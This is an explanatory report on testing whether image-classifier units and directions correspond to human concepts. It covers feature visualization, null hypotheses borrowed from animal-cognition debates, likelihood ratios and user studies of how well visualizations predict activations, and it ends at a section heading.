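# Testing whether neural network features match human concepts: null hypotheses, evidence and the weakness of visual resemblance

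## What it means to say that a network uses a human concept

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "sparrow" or "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until the labels are mostly right, so programmers don't have to write the rules themselves. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do, and they often want to know whether a network sorts images by the concepts people would use.

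In a typical case, a researcher picks one internal component of a network that classifies birds and generates an image that strongly activates that component. The image contains shapes that look like wings, so the researcher names the component the "wing" neuron and concludes that the network recognizes birds by their wings. Freiesleben and König (2023) warn against this inference in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, partly because such images probably also contain small forms that people overlook. The conclusion may still be true of some network, but it combines a claim about what the component responds to with a claim about how the network reaches its decisions, and each claim needs its own evidence.

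### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers. For example, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. A classifier passes these numbers through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights and adds up the products. In many networks, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

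This report mainly considers convolutional networks, in which each neuron receives input from only a small patch and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. The neurons that share a set of weights form a channel, and the channel's output is a map of where in the image the activation is high. The last layer produces one score per class, a final step turns the scores into probabilities, and the most probable class becomes the label.

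Engineers train such a network on labelled photographs (the ImageNet collection has 1.2 million of them in 1,000 classes) without specifying what it should look for. A procedure called gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, only to reduce the network's labelling errors. The network can therefore learn to use any property of the images that helps it label them correctly, whether or not people have a word for that property.

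Research on what networks learn often uses three terms. A *unit* is one neuron or one channel. A *direction* is a weighted sum of the units in a layer, such as 0.6 times the activation of unit 12 plus 0.8 times that of unit 40. A single unit is the simplest direction, with all the weight on that unit. A *feature* is the property of the input that a unit or direction responds to, such as a vertical edge or a patch of fur.

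Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. The glossary of *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as any single number computed from the input, while *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies the word to the direction itself. This looseness does harm when a writer treats "this direction exists" as if it meant "this direction stands for wings". Olah and colleagues guard against that by reserving "meaningful feature" for a feature that genuinely responds to a property someone can put into words.

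### How researchers picture a unit

The image in the bird example is a *feature visualization*. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes how to make one. The computer starts with an image of random noise and measures the unit's activation. Because the network is a smooth enough function of its input, the computer can calculate for every pixel whether a slight change in brightness or colour would raise that activation. It nudges all the pixels accordingly, then repeats the calculation on the new image. Most of the images in the article took 2,560 steps.

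Simply optimizing an image to activate a unit strongly produces fine-grained static that doesn't look like anything. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore shift the image by up to 16 pixels before every step, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. They also run the search in a transformed version of the image space, where fine-grained patterns have less of an advantage. A recognizable wing or dog's head in the resulting image therefore depends on both the network and these choices.

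The procedure can target a neuron at one position, a whole channel, a mixture of units, or the score for a class. Most published pictures show channels.

The other common method uses photographs instead of synthesized images. A researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network, records how strongly each one activates the unit, and looks at the ones that activate it most. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed raters 15 such images per unit, with the most activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them.

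Optimized images and photographs complement each other as evidence of what activates a unit. In a photograph, whatever activates the unit appears alongside other things, as a wing appears with feathers and often with sky. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert prefer optimization because it separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. Yet they concede that an optimized image normally shows one extreme example, while a collection of photographs also shows what activates the unit weakly or moderately.

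### Human concepts and other useful cues

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, so *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) uses a working definition in which a concept is a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, "metro" is a human concept, and so is "smartphone", though it was not one a hundred years ago.

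Freiesleben's definition of a human concept is easy to meet, and a feature that does not meet it now may do so later. Olah and colleagues found units that respond to fine detail on one side of a small region and blurred, slowly varying brightness on the other, apparently to find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background. They had not expected such a feature and had to coin a name for it, "high-low frequency detector". It became a human concept under Freiesleben's definition once they could explain it to each other. Being able to describe a feature is therefore weak evidence that a network classifies as people do. It is more useful to contrast human concepts with *non-human-like features*, which are properties that help the network predict but that people do not use, or do not notice, when they do the same task.

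Freiesleben describes four kinds of features that a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes. Some define the class, such as the object's overall shape. Others are likely cues that people also use, such as a sweater's pleats or a shoe's laces. A third kind predicts the class just as dependably, but people do not use it, such as the fine texture typical of sweaters. The fourth kind comes from quirks of the dataset, such as most of the sweaters being one colour or most of the shoes having the same background. These quirks are not necessary for the class and are unlikely to indicate it elsewhere.

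Similarly, a bird classifier might respond to the bird's body plan, the outline of a folded wing, a fine periodic pattern that plumage produces in photographs and that no birdwatcher looks for, or branches and sky. All of these can yield the correct label on a test set drawn from the same source as the training images, so high accuracy does not show which of them the network uses. The presence of a wing in the photograph does not show this either, since plumage and sky are usually there too.

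In documented cases, image models have identified things by features that people can easily describe but would not use for that purpose. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites models that identify elephants by their hide more than by their shape, and models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Freiesleben adds the example of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

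### The belief in edges first and object parts later

Many researchers have nevertheless expected networks to develop human concepts on their own. They expect early layers to detect edges, later layers to combine edges into textures and shapes, and the last layers to detect wheels, ears and heads, much as a person might describe an object by its parts. In Freiesleben's reconstruction, they reason that networks now do tasks that only people could do before, that people use concepts to do these tasks, and that networks must therefore have developed the same concepts and stored them in identifiable places, such as single units. The argument depends most on the third step, which has the least support, because a network could tell sweaters from shoes as well as people do without using the same concepts.

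There was some evidence for this belief. Bau and colleagues compared units' activation maps with images in which human annotators had marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, units matching colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while units matching objects and parts were more common in the fifth. Human raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units in the fifth layer, and they judged the label assigned by the automatic method apt for 71% of those 194.

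Olah and colleagues wrote that early layers contain edge and curve detectors, that later layers contain detectors for floppy ears and wheels, and that the network assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. After what they describe as thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they held that the typical neuron is understandable, or, if it isn't, that some other direction in activation space is. They also called their claims speculative and reported that the research community was divided over them, but retellings often leave out these cautions.

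Researchers held this view from roughly 2017 to 2020, but one of their own findings undermined the part about single units. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already described a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and such mixed units turned out to be common. Researchers now look for directions instead of units, mostly with sparse autoencoders. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of new units, only a few of which may be active at once. Each new unit corresponds to a direction in the original layer.

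It is unclear whether these directions match human concepts any better. Chiaburu and colleagues describe the results so far as inconclusive, and found that the standard measures of how interpretable such directions are do not correlate with one another. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, argue that a match has to be tested explicitly, because neither the design of the autoencoder nor the accuracy of its reconstruction guarantees one. *ESSI* (2026), a paper on searching through sparse-autoencoder features, calls readily understandable activations "the exception, not the norm". The question about the wing neuron therefore also applies to a "wing direction".

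### How a null hypothesis test works

To test a claim that looks plausible but could easily be wrong, researchers in statistics typically start from a default assumption, the *null hypothesis*, and keep it unless the data would be very surprising if it were true.

A simple default for the bird example is that the unit's activation is unrelated to whether a wing is visible. The researcher collects 100 photographs of birds with a visible wing and 100 without, and chooses in advance a *test statistic*, the number used to judge the default. Here it could be the average activation in the wing photographs minus the average in the others. Suppose the difference is 1.4.

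That number means little without a comparison. If the default is true, the labels "wing" and "no wing" are unrelated to the unit's activation, so assigning them at random should give differences of about the same size. A computer therefore shuffles the labels 10,000 times and recalculates the difference each time. If 30 of the shuffles produce a difference of 1.4 or more, the *p-value* is about 0.003. This is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that the default is true. People often misread it as the probability that the default is true, which the calculation does not give. The researcher rejects the default if the p-value falls below a threshold fixed beforehand, commonly 0.05.

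A test like this can go wrong in two ways. The first is a false positive, in which the researcher rejects a default that is true. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens in about one in twenty tests of true defaults, so a study that runs many tests can produce many false positives. Bau and colleagues compared units with 1,197 concepts, using a minimum degree of overlap rather than p-values. For the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, that makes about 306,000 pairs. If they had tested each pair at 0.05, about 15,000 would have passed even if no unit were related to any concept. A researcher who looks through enough units will therefore find one that seems to match a concept such as wings.

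The opposite mistake, a false negative, is to keep a default that is false. How often this happens depends on the strength of the effect, the noise in the measurements and the number of images. With three photographs of each kind, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so even a flawless wing detector cannot produce a p-value below 0.05. Failing to get below 0.05 is then guaranteed by the sample size and is not evidence that the unit does not respond to wings. More generally, failing to reject a default does not prove it. Even if the evidence so far does not require calling the unit a wing detector, the network may still respond to wings.

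The arithmetic also assumes that the researcher chose the statistic before seeing the results. In feature visualization, researchers instead chose the procedure by looking at its results. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, an essay on the method, points out that they repeatedly adjusted the procedure and kept the changes that made the pictures more intelligible to people. The essay compares this to adjusting an analysis until it yields a significant result. It concludes that the pictures belong to exploratory research, which is a good source of hypotheses but cannot also test them.

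How much we learn from rejecting a default assumption depends on what the assumption was. The shuffling test above could show convincingly that the unit's activation is related to visible wings, but a unit that responds to the texture of feathers would also pass, since photographs with a spread wing contain more feathers. Bau and colleagues explicitly stated their "default assumption" that a random mixture of units matches human concepts as readily as a single unit does. They rejected it because the number of distinct concepts matched fell by 80% when they replaced the 256 units with random mixtures. This is good evidence that single units in this layer match labelled concepts more often than arbitrary directions do. It doesn't show whether the network uses those concepts to classify, because the assumption they rejected was only about how readily units match concepts.

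## Which hypothesis should be the default

Someone who claims that a unit stands for wings has to reject the default hypothesis that it responds to something else, such as feather texture, sky or a pixel pattern nobody has noticed. Researchers disagree about whether to start from that hypothesis or to presume that a network that does a human task well probably uses human concepts.

### Reasons to presume non-human-like features

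Freiesleben and König doubt that classifiers arrive at human concepts by accident. They point out that people share concepts partly because they have to talk to each other about the world, which favours concepts that others can learn and apply. Training puts no such pressure on a classifier, which only has to get the labels right.

People also use the same concept for many tasks. Someone who knows what a wing is can recognize one on an aeroplane, draw one, and work out that a bird with a broken wing can't fly. Sorting photographs of birds requires none of these abilities. Freiesleben and König argue that simple classification doesn't need abstract concepts because a classifier can rely on shortcuts, which are cues that work on the available photographs without capturing what defines the class.

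Another of their reasons concerns training methods such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. If one unit carried all the information about wings, the network would lose that information whenever the unit was off, so training favours spreading it over many units. This is a good reason to doubt that a single unit stands for wings, but the network could still have a concept of wings spread over a hundred units, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the network's features are unlike ours.

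In experiments that Freiesleben describes, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that could raise or lower class selectivity, which is how differently a unit responds to different classes. Lowering selectivity could improve accuracy, and raising it made accuracy worse. Since a network can classify well without specialized units, high accuracy gives little reason to expect them.

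Freiesleben also speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do. Experiments with textures and imperceptible changes to images indicate that classifiers use some of these. The conjecture would make a non-human-like feature more likely for any given unit if training chose among useful features at random, but training finds some features much more readily than others, and those may overlap with ours. Nobody has counted the useful features either. The conjecture is a fair reason to ask for evidence from anyone who names a unit "wing", but we can't use it to estimate how likely the name is to be wrong.

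These reasons apply best to networks that learn only to label images. Freiesleben expects the search for concepts to be more promising in generative models, which produce images or text, because generating something requires a richer set of concepts than classifying it. Training a model to match photographs with captions written by people also pushes it somewhat towards the distinctions people make when they talk. The presumption against a match with human concepts should therefore be weaker for both kinds of model.

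### Reasons to presume human concepts

Engineers usually build a new image classifier by taking a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and training it further on the new task. This *transfer learning* works well even with few new photographs. Freiesleben argues that it would fail if the network had learned only the quirks of its first dataset. At least some of the network's features must therefore capture patterns that hold across tasks, as one would expect of concepts like "wheel" or "fur".

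Similar features also recur across networks. The early layers of convolutional networks contain edge detectors that closely resemble, and sometimes exactly match, ones that engineers had designed by hand. Olah and colleagues proposed that certain tasks require particular features, which any network that learns those tasks will develop.

Two broader hypotheses would explain why. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world favours certain summaries of it, such as "tree" for many leaves and branches, so very different learners end up with roughly the same ones. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, as networks improve, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even if they learned from different data. People had to learn to predict the same world as networks do, so if human concepts survived because they predict well, a network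 that predicts well should end up with many of them, whether or not it has to communicate with anyone.

There is also some direct evidence for particular concepts. A method that Kim and colleagues published in 2018 finds the direction in a layer that separates images containing a concept from images without it, then measures how the network's predictions change along that direction. Freiesleben reports that this method showed that one classifier relied on red, yellow and blue to recognize fire engines, and another relied on gender to recognize aprons, which it associated with women.

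This evidence makes it likely that image classifiers learn some human concepts, as Freiesleben also concludes, but it gives much weaker support to any particular label. Transfer and recurrence show that a feature is general, but people don't necessarily use every general feature. For example, the fine texture typical of sweaters could help a new clothing classifier as much as the old one, and every network trained on photographs of clothes might learn it, even though people ignore it when sorting laundry. Agreement between networks has the same limitation. Two networks could agree that sparrows look more like finches than like herons without either having a direction that represents wings.

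*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) defends an intermediate position. A *functional concept proxy* is a structure inside a network that gives it abilities like those a concept gives a person, or better ones, but breaks down in circumstances where the concept would not. Boge doesn't call these structures concepts, partly because of the kinds of mistakes networks make and partly because people can recombine their concepts and apply them to things that are not in front of them. If Boge is right, asking only whether a unit matches the concept "wing" may be too coarse a test for many units. A tester would also want to know the range of images over which the unit and the concept agree.

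### Variables a network uses and variables people understand

Some of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether a direction is a real variable in the network's computation, meaning that later layers use it and the output depends on it. The second is whether people can understand what it stands for.

A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter. The counter is a real variable in the program, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or output. Someone who saw only its values and the inputs would struggle to work out its purpose. A neural network could contain similar variables, which make sense only to someone who already understands the surrounding computation. Conversely, a direction in the network's activations may closely track a human concept, such as wings, even though later layers don't use it.

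Researchers have collected many examples of directions that seem to be real variables. These examples are evidence against the hypothesis that the network doesn't compute with such directions at all. They don't show that the network's features are human-like, because a direction could pass every test of being a real variable and still not match a human concept such as "wing". When a direction resists interpretation, it is hard to tell whether the researcher has picked out the wrong object or has found a real variable that people have no concept for.

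### The same dispute about animal minds

Psychologists who study animals have argued for over a century about whether to presume human-like processes. Darwin held that the mental difference between people and the higher animals was one of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) describes a continuing split between "romantic" researchers, who take animals to share many human psychological properties, and "killjoy" researchers, who deny them many human capacities. The killjoy position has support from Morgan's canon, a rule usually read as advice to prefer the explanation with the simplest psychological processes. Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British philosopher-psychologist, proposed it in the late nineteenth century. According to Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon*, it still has a significant hold on the field despite a long list of critiques.

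Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, show how much can depend on which explanation is treated as the null hypothesis. A chimpanzee stealing food prefers a piece that its competitor cannot see. Most comparative psychologists conclude that chimpanzees keep track of what others see, an ability they call mindreading. Daniel Povinelli and colleagues propose instead that the chimpanzee follows a rule about behaviour, roughly that an agent with a clear line of gaze to some food will stop others from taking it. They call this "behaviour-reading" hypothesis the null because it does not require the chimpanzee to infer a mental state, and they hold that there is no evidence for mindreading until someone rejects the null. But a supporter can add a suitable rule after each new experiment, so the null fits whatever the chimpanzees do and the mindreading hypothesis is never accepted.

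Bausman and Halina call this a *pseudo-null*. In an ordinary experiment, the null hypothesis describes the effect of nuisance factors that the researchers have randomized, such as the order of trials, and they estimate the size of that effect from the data. It makes sense that they must reject this hypothesis first, because otherwise the result could be noise. But behaviour-reading is a causal explanation of the chimpanzee's success, just as mindreading is, and Bausman and Halina see no reason to accept it by default.

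Their objection also applies to a careless version of the non-human-like default. In the shuffling test for the wing unit, the null hypothesis was that the unit's activation is unrelated to visible wings, and the shuffles showed what to expect if that were true. The hypothesis that the unit responds to some pattern that people don't notice doesn't predict any particular result. A sceptic can imagine such a pattern to explain anything the unit does, so no experiment could reject this default, and researchers learn nothing about the network by keeping it.

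The usual defence of a sceptical default is that a false positive is worse than a false negative. Bausman and Halina note that researchers commonly limit false positives to 5% while accepting false negatives at a rate of 20% or more. Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, deny that this practice justifies worrying more about wrongly attributing human traits to animals than about wrongly denying them, which they call "anthropectomy". Their shorter paper, *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, explains that a false negative is the milder mistake only if the researcher draws no conclusion about whether animals have the ability. Sceptics often go on to assert that animals lack it, and if the animals do have it, that assertion is as false as a mistaken claim that they have it. Andrews and Huss call this a Type IIA error and find no epistemic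 reason to prefer it to a false positive.

A researcher who declines to call a unit a wing detector makes the same mistake if they then write that the network does not recognize birds by their wings.

Andrews and Huss also doubt that there is a neutral way to pick the null. They quote a textbook that recommends choosing the dull or disappointing outcome, but people disagree about whether it would be more surprising if chimpanzees could read minds or if such close relatives of ours could not. Mikhalevich (2014), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, argues that choosing the null for its simplicity leads researchers to attribute sophisticated cognition to animals too rarely, and that the choice should instead be based on the relevant empirical and theoretical information.

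Mikhalevich's proposal has different implications for networks than for apes. According to Andrews and Huss, the primatologist Frans de Waal argues for expecting human-like cognition in chimpanzees because similar behaviour in closely related species probably has similar causes. A classifier shares no ancestor with us, so its success at labelling birds is weaker evidence that it uses methods like ours. Simplicity is little help in choosing a default, because it is unclear whether the hypothesis should be simple for a person or for the network. "Wing" is a simple description for a person, but a repeating texture may be simpler for a network whose neurons each respond to a small patch of the image. The best-evidenced default may also differ between layers. "Edge detector" is a reasonable starting point for a first-layer unit whose weights form a light stripe beside a dark one. A suggestive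 picture alone doesn't give comparable support to "wing" for a unit near the output.

### Doing without a default explanation

In *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, Dacey argues that even a well-chosen default distorts the evidence, because an explanation with slightly more support than its rival gets the same protected status as one with far more. Dacey would keep null hypotheses for the statistics of individual experiments but would not treat any explanation of the results as the default. Researchers would instead judge explanations by how well each accounts for all the evidence.

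For the wing unit, this means listing several hypotheses and working out where their predictions differ. An outline drawing of a bird has wings but no feather texture, while a feather boa has the texture but no wings. If the unit responds to wings, the drawing should activate it more, and if it responds to feather texture, the boa should. How strongly the result favours one hypothesis over the other can be expressed as the ratio of its probabilities under the two, and neither has to be rejected before the other can gain support.

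The number of candidate hypotheses matters. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* illustrates this with an experiment in which rooks had to get food out of a transparent tube without letting it drop into a trap. Seven of eight birds learned to solve their first tube, and all seven then solved a second design. The experimenters next built two more tubes that shared no useful visual cue, so no single rule about cues would work for both. One rook, Guillem, solved both.

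The failure of simple learned association as an explanation doesn't show that Guillem understood the causes at work. A more powerful form of associative learning could also produce this success, and so could knowledge of how solid objects behave without any grasp of gravity. The paper borrows the term "not-A-then-B error" for treating the failure of one explanation as proof of another, and recommends examining an animal's mistakes, biases and limits as well as its successes. Someone who shows that a unit doesn't respond to feather texture and concludes that it must respond to wings makes the same error. Images of fans, leaves and sails that activate the unit might reveal more about it than another hundred images of birds.

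Dacey's approach seems better than a fixed default for deciding between explanations that someone has spelled out. It helps less at the start, when there is one attractive picture and no list of rivals, and it can't compare an explanation nobody has thought of. At that stage, a modest default is enough, namely that nobody has yet shown that the label "wing" is right. Whoever proposes the label then has the burden of proof, but the default doesn't assert that the network's features are alien, and any specific rival also needs its own evidence.

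### What each mistake costs

Neyman and Pearson, who developed much of the theory of hypothesis testing, did not think mathematics could determine which error to guard against. In a passage that Bausman and Halina quote, they compare the choice to deciding how many judges must vote to convict a prisoner, which depends on the punishment and on the danger of releasing a criminal.

The loss from each kind of error determines how probable a label must be before we should act on it. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the label "wing" is right. Let *A* be the loss from acting on the label if it is wrong, and *B* the loss from setting it aside if it is right. Acting on the label has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and setting it aside has an expected loss of *p* × *B*. Acting has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*).

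Two people can agree about the evidence for a claim about a network and still be right to act differently, because their mistakes would have different consequences. Suppose an auditor has to decide whether to certify a classifier that stops a wind farm's turbines when an eagle approaches. The developer says that the classifier recognizes eagles by the shape of their wings. If it actually relies on the sky behind them, it may miss an eagle flying in front of a hillside. If the auditor judges that certifying the classifier on a false claim would be 20 times as bad as withholding the certificate when the claim is true, the claim has to be at least 20/21 probable, or about 95%, to justify certification. A scientist exploring the same network might lose a week by following up a false claim and a finding worth four weeks' work by dropping a true one, so a probability above 20% is enough to justify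 following it up.

For an auditor, a sceptical default is cautious when a feature's match with a human concept would be reassuring, as with the eagle's wings, but not when it would be alarming. The classifier that associated aprons with women, for example, relied on a concept it should not have used. An auditor who presumed that its features were unlike human ones, and demanded strong evidence otherwise, would have been inclined to approve it. When a match would be alarming, missing a real one is the more serious mistake, so the auditor should act on weaker evidence.

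Auditors can also rely less on the label. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) considers how to assess the risk of a deployed model if one's livelihood and reputation depended on it. Potts would rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term, and would invest in interpretability for the longer term, when such tests start to fail. For the wind farm, that would mean testing the classifier on eagles in front of hillsides, whatever anyone believes about its units.

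A scientist who presumes that a network's features match human concepts may give a feature a familiar name, stop investigating too early and miss what is new in it. In Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" problem, a network succeeds through features that hold up well on new data but for which no human yet has a concept. The name contrasts with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. One of Boge's main examples of prediction advancing faster than understanding is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, it matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements in two-thirds of the test cases. Earlier that year, a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding project, had remarked that AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly increasing our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its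 structure.

Presuming that features are alien can also mislead, since a scientist who expects this may not test a simple description that happens to be right. Exploratory work can tolerate either mistake for a while because later experiments can correct it. Mistakes become more dangerous when people outside the laboratory rely on the labels. Freiesleben notes that some methods already give end users explanations that assume units represent human concepts. A scientist might reasonably spend a week testing a label that has a 20% chance of being right, but the same label may then reach an auditor who needs 95% confidence, without any record of which standard it met.

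## Why partial visual resemblance is weak evidence

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a unit detects wings, then generates a feature visualization and finds wing-like shapes in it. How much this should raise their confidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of such a picture if the unit detects wings divided by its probability if it doesn't.

### How far a picture should move the probability

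The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the label is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A probability of 0.20 gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose a wing detector yields a picture with wing-like shapes with probability 0.9, and a unit that doesn't detect wings does so with probability 0.6. The second probability is high because the unit belongs to a bird classifier, where units that respond to feather texture or whole birds could easily produce such shapes too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, so the odds that the unit detects wings rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability rises from 0.20 to only 0.27.

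Suppose wing detectors pass a test with probability 0.8 and other units pass it with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 16, so a pass raises the probability that a unit is a wing detector from 0.20 to 0.80. This test misses more real wing detectors than the picture does, but a pass is much stronger evidence because other units rarely pass.

The auditor of the eagle classifier needed a probability of 20/21, or odds of 20. Starting from odds of 0.25, the evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of 80. Two independent passes on tests like the one above would be more than enough. At a likelihood ratio of 1.5 per picture, it would take eleven independent pictures. But pictures of one unit made by one procedure are not independent, because if feather texture once produced something like a wing, it will probably do so again.

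A more striking picture is stronger evidence, but only if the researcher didn't have to search for it. Suppose a layer has 512 channels that don't detect wings, and 2% of such channels give a strikingly wing-like picture by accident. A researcher who looks through all of them will find about ten such pictures. If the layer also has five real wing detectors, and 90% of those give a striking picture, the researcher will find four or five more. A striking picture then has about a 31% chance of coming from a wing detector, even though a wing detector is 45 times likelier than another channel to produce one. Readers of a publication that shows a single picture therefore need to know how many units the researchers looked at before choosing it.

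### How wing-like pictures arise without wing detectors

Part of the resemblance comes from the constraints that keep an optimized image from turning into static. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that such hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network. Some recent methods constrain the image further by searching for a text prompt, or its numerical equivalent, that makes an image generator produce a strongly activating picture. A generator trained on ordinary pictures tends to draw recognizable things. If a unit responds to a fine periodic pattern, the generator may well draw a bird's wing that contains the pattern, and the viewer cannot tell which part of the picture activated the unit.

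The result also depends on where the search starts. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that the search increases activation until it reaches a *local maximum*, where no small change to the image raises activation further, and that there may be many of these. The researcher also chooses the step size and when to stop. Freiesleben reproduces three images made for the same unit with slightly different starting points and objectives. People might see cat heads in one, car fronts in another and bee bodies in the third. The usual conclusion is that the unit responds to several unrelated things, but Freiesleben questions whether three unrepresentative images can show that it stands for anything nameable.

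Rerunning the search gives a researcher more chances to find a resemblance. If a unit that doesn't detect wings produces a wing-like picture in one run out of five (another invented figure), the probability of getting at least one such picture in ten independent runs is about 0.89. Showing all ten pictures would remove most of this problem.

People then have to interpret the picture, and they are better at recognizing familiar things than at noticing unfamiliar ones. Freiesleben expects a strong confirmation bias towards human concepts, because the images look unnatural and are ambiguous enough that people can be selective about what they see. Someone who has already heard the word "wing" is even more prone to this bias.

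The user study in *VITAL* (2025), which introduces a newer visualization method, gave 58 participants three tasks. They rated how well a picture matched a given word, rated how well it matched photographs that strongly activated the unit, and described a picture in their own words without any hint. Only the last task resembles the situation of a researcher who doesn't yet know what a unit responds to. *VITAL*'s pictures did best on that task too, leading by more than 0.2 in the median score for how similar the descriptions were to the intended content. This is good evidence that people find the new pictures easier to understand, but weaker evidence that the pictures are accurate, because a method can also make pictures easier to name by leaving out whatever people have no name for.

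Even an accurate picture shows only what activates a unit most strongly. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warned that genuine examples can mislead by showing one facet of what a unit responds to. A unit might respond most strongly to spread wings and somewhat less to fans, palm leaves and venetian blinds. Its most activating images would then all show wings, but "wing" would poorly describe its response to most photographs.

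Photographs of wings also tend to show feathers and sky, so it is hard to tell which of these a unit responds to. Researchers can test whether optimized images avoid this problem by asking people to predict the unit's responses from each kind of image.

### What people can predict from the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on units inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images, either optimized images or photographs, that strongly activated a channel of Inception V1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, also activated it strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

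In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs. Photographs also made them more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they were close to chance. A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave the same ranking, and people who knew the technique did no better than people who didn't. With a single reference image, which is how publications often present a unit, accuracy fell to 65% for an optimized image and 73% for a photograph.

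The pictures therefore carry information about the units. The experiment is also evidence against one form of the selection worry, since accuracy was only slightly, and not significantly, higher for channels chosen for their clear pictures than for channels chosen at random. But participants could have answered correctly without identifying the right concept. Someone who wrongly takes a feather-texture unit for a wing detector will still choose a photograph of a gull over one of a teapot. Photographs may have worked so well partly because cues that occur together in the reference images also occur together in the test images. Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy so that they could find out how helpful the pictures could be at best, and they report that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer.

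More recent work suggests that people might pass such tests by matching images on visual similarity, without working out what the unit detects. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced the participants with a program. It compares each of the two test images with a unit's nine most activating images, using a numerical measure of visual similarity, and picks the closer match. The program uses no hypothesis about what the unit detects, yet its accuracy was often at or near the maximum. Its choices agreed moderately well with those of human participants for units in earlier layers, and less well for later layers.

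*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of more recent vision models, identifies another shortcut. The usual test also shows participants the images that activate the unit least. In one example, these images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. That is enough to solve the task, even though it is hard to say what the unit does respond to. As a control, the study replaces the strongly activating reference images with images that carry little or no information about the feature. If the test measured only understanding of the feature, people should then do no better than chance. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants had already said that the least activating images were important in their decisions.

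A harder task is to predict how covering part of an image changes a unit's activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of photographs that strongly activated a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. This comes closer to testing whether they understand what causes the response, because someone who knows whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face should be able to predict which square reduces the activation more.

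The experiment recruited 323 people online, and the two first authors also took part as experts. Online participants were right 67% of the time with optimized images as references, and did equally well with photographs. Without any references, they were right 60% of the time, because the test images alone contain some clues to the answer. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%. The experts, who had designed the task and were motivated to do well, did only slightly better than the online participants.

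The pictures improved accuracy by about seven percentage points, and the optimized ones showed no advantage in the respect for which researchers had preferred them. The test is limited because a square of fixed size can't neatly cover a wing or an eye. Accuracy also varied widely between units. People found one that apparently responded to a yellow-and-black pattern easy, but for most units they were close to chance or just above it.

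*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a more favourable result from a similar task with 174 participants. The kind of visualization participants had seen, if any, significantly predicted whether they chose correctly. The units came from the output layer, where each one corresponds to a class the network was trained to label. A unit for "goldfish" should respond to something that goes with goldfish, so participants who see a goldfish in the picture can work out what to keep in view. The supposed wing neuron is inside the network, where no training label defines what it stands for. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier one or carry over to the wing neuron.

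### Larger networks and less extreme images

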